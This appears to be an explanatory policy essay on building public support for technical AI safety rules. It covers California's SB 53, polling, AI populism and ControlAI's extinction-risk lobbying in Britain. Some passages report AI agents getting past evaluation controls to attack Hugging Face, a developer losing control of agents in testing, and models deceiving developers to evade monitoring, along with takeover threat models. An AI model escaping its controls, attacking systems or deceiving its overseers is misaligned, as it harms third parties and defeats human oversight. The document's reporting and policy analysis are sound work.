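# Winning support for technical AI safety rules from a public hostile to AI

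## What technical AI rules require and what the public wants

Technical AI safety rules are legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. A company might have to test a system for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the government or allow outside audits. Specialists in AI safety ask for such rules mainly because of extinction risk, the possibility that humanity dies out because advanced AI escapes human control or someone misuses it. Many of them call this "existential risk".

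Voters in the United States and Britain are also wary of AI, and many want governments to regulate it. They tend to worry more about problems that affect them directly, such as lost jobs, harm to children, power bills and surveillance. Campaigners for technical rules therefore have much public feeling on their side but no obvious way to use it, and they disagree about what to do.

### One law in force: California's SB 53

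California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems.

The act covers companies based on how much computation they use to train an AI model. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) through an enormous series of simple calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 of these calculations. A machine performing a billion billion calculations a second would need about three years to do that many. The total includes both the first training run and later fine-tuning. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a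 "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

Counting calculations is attractive partly because a company can estimate the total before it starts, whereas nobody can be sure in advance what a new model will be able to do. But the count is only a proxy for danger. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, accepts it as a workable proxy but argues for definitions based on what models can do. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes, which is one reason the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), considers the act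 a poor model for Congress.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This definition excludes job losses, higher power bills and a chatbot that harms one child.

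| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan ("frontier AI framework") | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public, minus redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | At or before release | The public, minus redactions |
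| Summary of risks from the company's own internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a "critical safety incident" | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice an authority such as the police |

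A company's safety plan must describe, among other things, how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. The company chooses the plan's content, but a large developer may not break its own plan, mislead the public about it, or fail to file. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in that class, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. It does not require audits, because legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

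### The act since the Hugging Face attack

SB 53, California's first AI safety law, faced its first serious test in July 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledged that its experimental models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that California officials believed the episode did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

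That result is unsurprising given the definitions. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, whereas Hugging Face counted five customer datasets that the agents had accessed. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, seems closer to what happened, but it applies only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk.

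OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under California's general law against unfair competition and for public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had disclosed 27.

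A set of recommendations followed two days later, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of this is law yet. Two newer California statutes deal with auditors, but one creates a voluntary scheme and the other a registry that opens in 2029. Neither obliges a developer to undergo an audit, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. California still has few binding duties on frontier developers beyond those in SB 53.

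Other states have copied California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California, and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

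A federal law or order could preempt, or override, all of these state laws. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, though no federal statute does so today. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts at preemption so far: an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House framework in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. An early draft of a House bill combined disclosure of catastrophic risks with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

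The bill to watch now is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As written, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those are the subjects of SB 53 and of much of what California wants to add. The bill would leave state protections for minors in place, so a preemption law like this could remove technical rules while keeping the AI laws that voters are most likely to have heard of. Trahan has since called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

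### Why such a rule is hard to explain

SB 53 directly stops very little. Moses observes that no current law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A company can publish a plan, follow it, and still release a model that outsiders think is reckless.

The act benefits the public only indirectly. Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Policymakers who regulate early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed, so the act makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. This is a respectable argument, but to be persuaded by it, voters must care about a filing requirement because it might lead to a better law. Voters also can't see much of the evidence. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law,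 and the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

The vocabulary of technical rules is also unfamiliar. Few people have a sense of how much computation 10^26 operations is, or why that number should determine which companies are regulated. And if the rules work, the harm they are meant to prevent doesn't happen, so campaigners have no victims or photographs to show the public.

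Attorney General Bonta's announcement of the OpenAI lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), discusses the same subject in words anyone can understand. It argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". "Tell the state when your AI attacks another company" would be just as easy to understand, but in July the officials who administer SB 53 did not think the law required that much.

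### What the polls show

The newest American figures are on AI data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. In a poll that CNBC reported on 24 October 2026, 63% of voters did not want one nearby and 13% would support one. Democrats were the most opposed, with 80% against and 4% in favour. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) repeats these numbers without the sample size or the full question, though it specifies "nearby" as within ten miles of home for some groups. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, which found that Americans had grown more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment.

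McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that 26% of American voters have positive feelings about AI and 46% have negative ones. Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates*, a post on a social science blog, collects a longer series of polls asking Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, then stayed roughly level, at 50% in June 2025, when 10% were more excited. The same post reports that in February 2026, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years and 16% expected a positive one. It also reports that 63% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

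British opinion looks much the same. In a nationally representative survey of nearly 3,000 adults, which Artificial Futures cites without a date, 69% were concerned about AI, 19% were excited, and 85% supported stronger laws to make AI safe.

Trust in the industry is low. Only 10% of that British sample had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines, and 68% thought AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations". In an American study that asked AI experts and the public the same questions, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public.

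71% of Americans believe AI will make their personal information less secure. The British researchers sorted people into types, and even among the "Hopeful Regulators", the type friendliest to AI, 95% believed that AI leads to fake photos and videos, 68% that it reduces privacy and 44% that it threatens children's safety. Because the pollsters named each harm, these answers don't show which harm people would name first.

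Most of these figures come from secondary sources, without the exact questions. Small changes in wording can move results by several points, so a gap of a few points between two polls means little. The direction of opinion is hard to doubt, because it is the same in polls from two countries.

### Regulation of what?

The 85% of people in Britain who want stronger AI laws have not said which laws they want. They could include people who want chatbots kept away from children, a ban on facial recognition, compensation for lost work, or a law like SB 53.

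Legislators have the same latitude. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and McGuire notes that they ranged from simple disclosure requirements to safety testing mandates to bans on new data centres. The White House could also present its March 2026 framework as a response to public worry because it backed federal child safety measures, even though it sought to preempt state rules. A politician who supports the framework can truthfully tell voters that he favours regulating AI.

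Answers to more specific questions show how little we learn from the general one. CNBC asked supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement whether companies should keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Nearly 55% said yes, and 27% preferred a pause. Yet only 29% of them would support a data centre within ten miles of home, and 40% would oppose it. Many of them seem to want AI development to continue without a data centre nearby. Neither answer shows what they would think of a requirement to report incidents within 15 days.

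### Salience and AI populism

Opinion is what people think of an issue when asked. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things they care about, and so how likely it is to affect what they do. People can have a strong opinion about an issue that isn't salient to them at all. McGuire contrasts the hostile figures with Gallup's list of the issues Americans considered most important, on which AI did not appear. A legislator can safely disappoint voters who dislike AI if they vote on other issues, such as the price of food.

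The change in 2026 seems to be in how much AI matters to voters. In the spring, the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) that AI was rising in salience faster than any other issue among American voters. AI started from a low base, and it was still rarely the headline issue in November's midterm elections, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026).

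Sun also calls much of the new feeling AI populism, a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted" as well as a technology. AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are making AI and pushing it onto an unwilling public to enable layoffs and surveillance. They object to a change in society that nobody asked them about, so it hardly matters to them whether they find ChatGPT useful or whether evidence shows that self-driving cars are safer. Examples include local fights against data centres and artists' campaigns against colleagues who use AI. Sun suggests that the most extreme examples are violent, such as the attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

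This is awkward for specialists because, Sun argues, caring a lot about AI no longer goes with knowing a lot about it. Sun expects that most people who fight over AI policy from now on will be interested in how it bears on beliefs and agendas they already had. Artificial Futures, whose author grew up in Hungary and has seen populism at close quarters, goes further and predicts that some opportunistic political force will organise the anger professionally and demand a ban, since "ban it" is an easier message than careful regulation. If this forecast is right, the popular demand will be simpler and more drastic than anything in SB 53, and may have little to do with it.

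### The groups involved and the problem they face

Safety advocates want technical rules because they fear AI could cause catastrophe or extinction. They include Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, which the California Assembly identifies as two of the three sponsors of SB 53.

AI populists want to hold the technology back by whatever means are most readily available, often a moratorium, or temporary ban, on building data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium until strong regulations are in place.

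Labour unions want to protect jobs and have a say in how employers use AI, and child-safety groups want limits on the chatbots and other products that children use. Both groups had their own causes long before AI. Sun found that unions, environmentalists and social conservatives were all hurrying to produce an AI plan in the spring of 2026.

AI companies oppose some rules and ask for others. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines this plan. Companies, their executives and their investors also fund super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

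Politicians can satisfy a public hostile to AI in many ways, and almost all of them are easier to explain than a technical rule. This is a problem for safety advocates, and there are four main views on how to respond.

One approach is to tell voters and lawmakers plainly that AI could kill everyone, on the theory that people can handle the truth and that nothing milder justifies the rules. A second is to start from everyday concerns the public already has, such as jobs and children, and lead from there to the technical measures. A third is to join a broad alliance with unions, parents, churches and opponents of data centres. Its supporters accept partners who want different things because they think only a movement that large can beat the companies' money. The fourth is to leave the public mostly out of it and rely on experts, narrow campaigns and bargains with the industry. Its supporters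 distrust mass politics for this purpose because what the public demands may not make AI safer.

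## Telling voters and lawmakers directly about extinction risk

Supporters of the direct approach think campaigners should lead with their real reason for wanting rules. These campaigners believe that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, could kill everyone, and several companies are trying to build it. The best-known campaigners want governments to go much further than a law like SB 53, by forbidding superintelligence outright and by testing and licensing the powerful systems that fall short of it.

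### The case for plain warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state the danger in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a model by adjusting its weights until it scores well, but nobody can read its goals from those weights. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system that learns to succeed at long, difficult tasks to pursue goals that only loosely match its makers' intentions. They compare this to human taste. Sugar contains energy, so evolution favoured people who sought it out, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

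A superintelligence with odd goals would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and it could take them without hating anyone. Engineers normally learn from failures, but this failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the race, with advanced chips kept where inspectors can monitor them. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. Voters who have heard only that AI might be biased or disrupt the job market have no reason to accept such drastic limits, so advocates have to warn them about extinction first. Soares has also argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an advocate who seems embarrassed to mention extinction teaches a politician that the subject is embarrassing. Yudkowsky has since written that some politicians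 turned out to be far more sensible than he had expected.

The title has critics, including the policy writer Anton Leicht. It also implies near certainty, whereas many people who take the danger seriously put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%. Campaigners can warn plainly at either level of confidence, but "everyone will die" is much harder to defend in a meeting than "the people building this say it might kill us".

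### Alfour's four steps

Gabriel Alfour originated ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a lobbying method based on warning people directly about extinction risk. ControlAI is a nonprofit campaign group that has done most of its work in Britain. Its staff try to tell everyone who matters in a democracy about the risk, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. Alfour thinks most politicians have never heard of the danger.

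Alfour divides the work into four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets people's attention with advertisements for the public and unsolicited emails to politicians. Campaigners then inform people through articles or, for politicians, in-person briefings. ControlAI skips persuasion, which Alfour defines as getting people to care and calls "literally the easiest step", because people already want to stay alive. It has put most of its effort into attention and information and is now moving on to action.

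This holds only under a narrow definition of persuasion. Nearly everyone cares about extinction, but a politician also has to believe that AI might cause it. ControlAI's staff try to convince politicians of this during the briefing, largely by appealing to authority. Alfour most often cites a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many leading researchers. Alfour admits that the statement is getting old, and ControlAI has found that politicians see one signature from years ago as a weak response from people who fear human extinction.

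The effect of a good conversation may also wear off. The head of a French think tank that briefs officials on the same risks thinks that a single meeting changes almost nothing, and that politicians need to hear a message several times from people who don't work together. ControlAI similarly assumes that an average person must see a message seven to ten times to remember it.

Alfour's most contentious claim is that others in AI safety who fear extinction always find something more comfortable to do than tell the public, a pattern he calls "the Spectre". Engineers join safety teams at AI companies or test models for dangerous abilities, policy specialists join think tanks that hardly ever mention extinction, and donors fund all of it. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together, he argues, they delayed the warning by ten years. Before ControlAI adopted its plan, he writes, experts advised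 the group to talk about current issues because extinction and binding regulation lay too far outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking foolish. Alfour thinks this advice came from a wish to look respectable. He also considers it dishonest for someone who believes in the risk to work on AI policy without saying so, whether or not tact gets better results.

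The French think tank's head describes one example of the pattern, a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups. Most of the groups had already signed a public call for international "red lines" on AI, yet the final text named no specific risk. Its drafters feared that officials would stop reading at the first risk they disagreed with. That fear was reasonable, but the omission left officials no better informed about what worried the drafters most.

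ControlAI is also wary of the general hostility to AI that other campaigners hope to use. A ban on superintelligence would make countries give up economic and military advantages, so the group expects governments to look for half-measures. It thinks only a public that understands the extinction risk will hold out for the ban, and that vague dislike of AI sometimes does harm. The group once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk.

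### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024, with about three staff and no contacts in Parliament. By February 2026, Alfour claimed, the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and 112 had backed its campaign statement. The number of backers reached 125 by 5 May, according to lgonza, who assessed the campaign with a co-author and recommends that donors give it more money. About half of the politicians the group met who did not already support the campaign signed afterward. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, its website's front page, still gave the number as "over 125" in August, so recruitment seems to have slowed over the summer.

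In January 2026 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, held two debates on the subject. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping to prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Other speakers readily moved to different worries, according to the official parliamentary record (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Kidron talked about Britain's dependence on American technology firms, and Baroness Bennett about power cuts and flood warnings. Baroness Foster spoke about both superintelligence and talking teddy bears. Baroness Cass shared the concern about children and chatbots, but said she was even more worried about superintelligence.

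The debate on 29 January, on an international moratorium, stayed closer to the subject. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, compared the task to Cold War arms treaties. The bishop of Hereford and the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger supported a moratorium. Others accepted the danger but did not support a moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce it, and asked the government to consult on a law compelling companies to open their models to safety testing. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium impossible while Donald Trump was president, and wanted companies to report what they were doing and submit to audits.

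Testing, reporting and audits are all technical rules of the kind that specialists want. Here two experienced legislators asked for them without any story about jobs or children to draw them in, because they had been thinking about losing control of AI. This is good evidence that a plain warning can help technical rules even among people who reject a ban. It didn't move the government, however. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said that ministers were prepared to take further action but declined to speculate about legislation. Days later Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, asked when ministers expected superintelligence and what it would do to the country. In reply, as Hansard (2026) shows, Lord Leong pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. By July Berger was leading the push in Westminster through ControlAI, according to Ahmed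 (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

### What a signature is worth

A critic who went through the 112 names in February counted about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic then picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images from the chatbot Grok, and the effect of data centres on the climate. The critic also pointed to an early day motion, a sort of petition among MPs that rarely leads to a debate, which drew 33 signatures that month. The critic concluded that enough MPs dislike AI to make it fairly easy to find 35 who will sign something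 against it.

Lake's speech also poses a difficulty for Alfour, because it relied heavily on a kind of work he counts among the distractions. Experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour, gave Lake, a supporter of Alfour's campaign, something concrete to tell Parliament.

Alfour replied that he had wanted to show that experts were wrong to say politicians could not be told about extinction risk, not to report on ControlAI's impact. He complained that the critic had left out the 150 briefings and the two debates. The critic admitted leaving out the debates but was not much impressed by them, since the Lords discuss several subjects every working day. The critic also doubted that the experts had been proved wrong, because they might still be right if they had advised ControlAI to seek more support for the AI Security Institute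 before demanding a moratorium.

Alfour is right that campaigners can raise extinction with politicians without ending the conversation, since more than a hundred have signed a statement containing the word. He also claimed that his method works and the respectable alternatives don't, but the signatures don't prove that. Five MPs is a small sample, and ControlAI's own count of public declarations is a better measure. In the spring it counted 21 in Britain in which a lawmaker, after a briefing, explicitly mentioned AI extinction risk or the need to prevent superintelligence. It had about 120 supporters at the time, so at most roughly one in five had gone on to make such a declaration.

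The wording of the statement helps to explain the gap. Its first sentence says that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk a global priority, which is true and which a politician can accept without having any opinion about AI. Signatories also call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, which is a real commitment. But the statement doesn't mention a ban, and signatories ask the government only to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation", so a Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to keep its word.

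lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's speed of recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient. The comparison is not independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose all this and publish their figures, so readers can check the result.

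ControlAI's recruitment looks less impressive for the Commons alone. About 46 of its 125 supporters were MPs, or roughly three for each month of the campaign. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, also about three a month, with no more parliamentary staff than ControlAI. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year. ControlAI deserves credit for starting with an idea that few politicians had heard of, whereas climate change and Europe were already familiar. Still, its recruitment seems respectable for a new cause rather than exceptional.

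The most successful comparable campaign is the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to demand a binding climate law. It collected 412 MPs' signatures on an early day motion, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. More than 100 organisations also joined the campaign, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. ControlAI's mailing list has about as many subscribers, but only a quarter of them live in Britain, and they had sent just over 10,000 emails. Briefing politicians one at a time is less work than building a mass movement, but it gives MPs less reason to fear the voters if they do nothing.

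### From a statement to a ban

Another reader of Alfour's essay objected that attention and information might be enough to get politicians to sign a vague statement, but not to pass a law that stops people from making a lot of money. The reader argued that politicians would have to share the underlying worldview to pass such a law. Alfour answered that he wants to lead them through a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. ControlAI has since made two harder requests.

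| Request | What a supporter endorses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement, from December 2024 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI, with no details | 125 lawmakers by May 2026, about 46 of them MPs |
| Amendment to a cybersecurity bill, March 2026 | A ministerial power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency | 11 MPs as co-sponsors |
| Letter to the prime minister, September 2026 | A British ban on superintelligence and a global treaty | More than 70 MPs and peers |

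The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the amendment, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes as possibly the first definition of superintelligence in any law. Sobel then introduced a full ban, also drafted by ControlAI, in the Commons on 8 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* shows how much more a law demands than a statement. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly develops one could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would have to order the model destroyed.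 By comparison, SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The ban would also extend well beyond superintelligence. The same penalties would apply to anyone who sets out to automate AI research without close human direction. AI companies are already trying to do this, as Lord Fairfax complained in January. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons. The largest suppliers of computing power would keep customer registers and show them to the government on request. Some of these provisions are themselves technical rules, and a minister could adopt the registers without adopting the life sentences.

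Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence on British soil would be like a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", a warning about sovereignty as much as extinction. He used a procedure that lets an ordinary MP make a short speech for a new law. The bill's second reading, the main debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November, but bills of this type come last in the queue for debating time and often get none. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that they very rarely become law without government support.

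More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back this bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is still a partial answer to the February criticism, because its signatories endorsed a specific and drastic policy and were about three-quarters as numerous as the mild statement's Westminster supporters. A few politicians have also taken up the cause themselves. Sobel called in July for the government to treat superintelligence as a national security priority, and Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argues that it should be prohibited because no state has an interest in a technology that could extinguish humanity.

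Most of these supporters have no power over government policy, and the ministers who do rarely hear from ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They caution that ControlAI was targeting backbenchers, so the figures don't compare equal efforts to reach ministers. Still, the gap shows why a long list of supportive backbenchers might not change a minister's mind.

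The government may still do something smaller. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring targeted measures against national security risks. A month later, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). If technical rules result, ControlAI will have some claim to the credit, but so will the AI companies and government testers whose disclosures about misbehaving models were alarming regulators in the same months.

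### The campaign abroad and the danger of a race

ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. In Canada, a single employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed, and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on unusual talent or on conditions particular to Britain. In the United States, one or two staff had met 18 members of Congress and people from more than 90 congressional offices by the spring of 2026. The briefings have not yet produced a law in any of the four countries.

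On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, though nothing shows that ControlAI's briefings led to it. The bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a Google DeepMind software engineer who called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Alfour has been asking for this kind of candour. Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

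ControlAI believes it mainly lacks money. It estimates that $50 million a year would give it roughly a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and $500 million a year roughly 30%. These are guesses, and the group has no record of similar forecasts to check them against. The estimates rest on the assumption that the campaign has few natural opponents, since almost nobody wants to die. But companies and investors who doubt the danger have reason to oppose a ban, because they have a great deal to lose from it.

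Some people who share ControlAI's fears think its briefings could make matters worse, because politicians who hear that AI may become the most powerful technology in history will want to have it first. Elon Musk was worried about AI when he helped found OpenAI, which then became a leader in the race. ControlAI replies that founders and researchers were acting as they always do, whereas democratic decisions involve many people, which favours caution if those people understand that nobody would control the result. Its supporters cite the treaties that limited nuclear weapons, though critics respond that governments also built those weapons.

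A listener can accept the warning and still oppose a one-sided moratorium, as Lord Markham did when speaking for the Conservatives in the second Lords debate. He agreed that superintelligence was dangerous and called a 10% risk of disaster "pretty significant", but he argued that whoever built it first would probably take everything. He feared North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first more than he feared the West doing so. He did want almost unlimited resources for opening up the models and checking them.

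## Starting from jobs, children and other everyday concerns

ControlAI stopped campaigning against deepfakes so that it could talk only about extinction. Supporters of the second approach instead want campaigners to talk to the public about jobs, children and mental health, and to use the resulting pressure to win technical rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They take extinction risk seriously themselves, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public on AI.

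### From public worry to technical rules

They first argue that politicians have to respond to an issue when many voters care about it. When few do, companies, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, which in the United States currently favours the AI industry. Another supporter of the approach, a technology entrepreneur, accepts research that found the wishes of average Americans to have almost no independent effect on policy, but thinks this finding describes issues that few people are watching. Lobbying works best on obscure questions, and what goes into a frontier developer's safety plan is one of the most obscure.

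Trippenbach and colleagues then argue that warnings about extinction have not made AI salient. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement received enormous coverage, but Google searches for "AI extinction" rose only briefly and from a very low level. That November's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park barely affected them. About 60% of people told pollsters that they were concerned about losing control of AI, but few of them did anything about it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

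Everyday harms get people's attention, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot, and the lawsuit that followed. In surveys across five countries, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. In the group's own test of campaign messages, jobs and children also ranked first and extinction last. The search figures are the weakest of this evidence, because a few weeks of curiosity about a tragedy do not amount to a political movement, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves call search data volatile.

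The last claim is that politicians under this pressure may pass structural rules, which govern how companies develop AI in general. A scandal about suicides could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with the staff and powers to inspect models for one danger could later inspect them for others. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one agenda. They call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction, and admit that a campaign could stall at age limits or parental controls. Other supporters cite Britain's Online Safety Act. For anyone whose main fear is extinction, the plan depends on this last claim.

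### Three barriers and two levers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. This reason draws on terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of death through self-esteem and the values of their culture. According to the theory, a reminder of death makes them defend those values harder and reject whatever unsettles them. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention, but most of them then dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it.

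Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. In an old story, a man asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The request sounds modest, but filling all 64 squares would take more than 18 quintillion grains. Even educated people who know about this bias guess too low. AI that helps build better AI might improve in a similar way, so forecasts of that process, such as the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, seem far-fetched to most readers.

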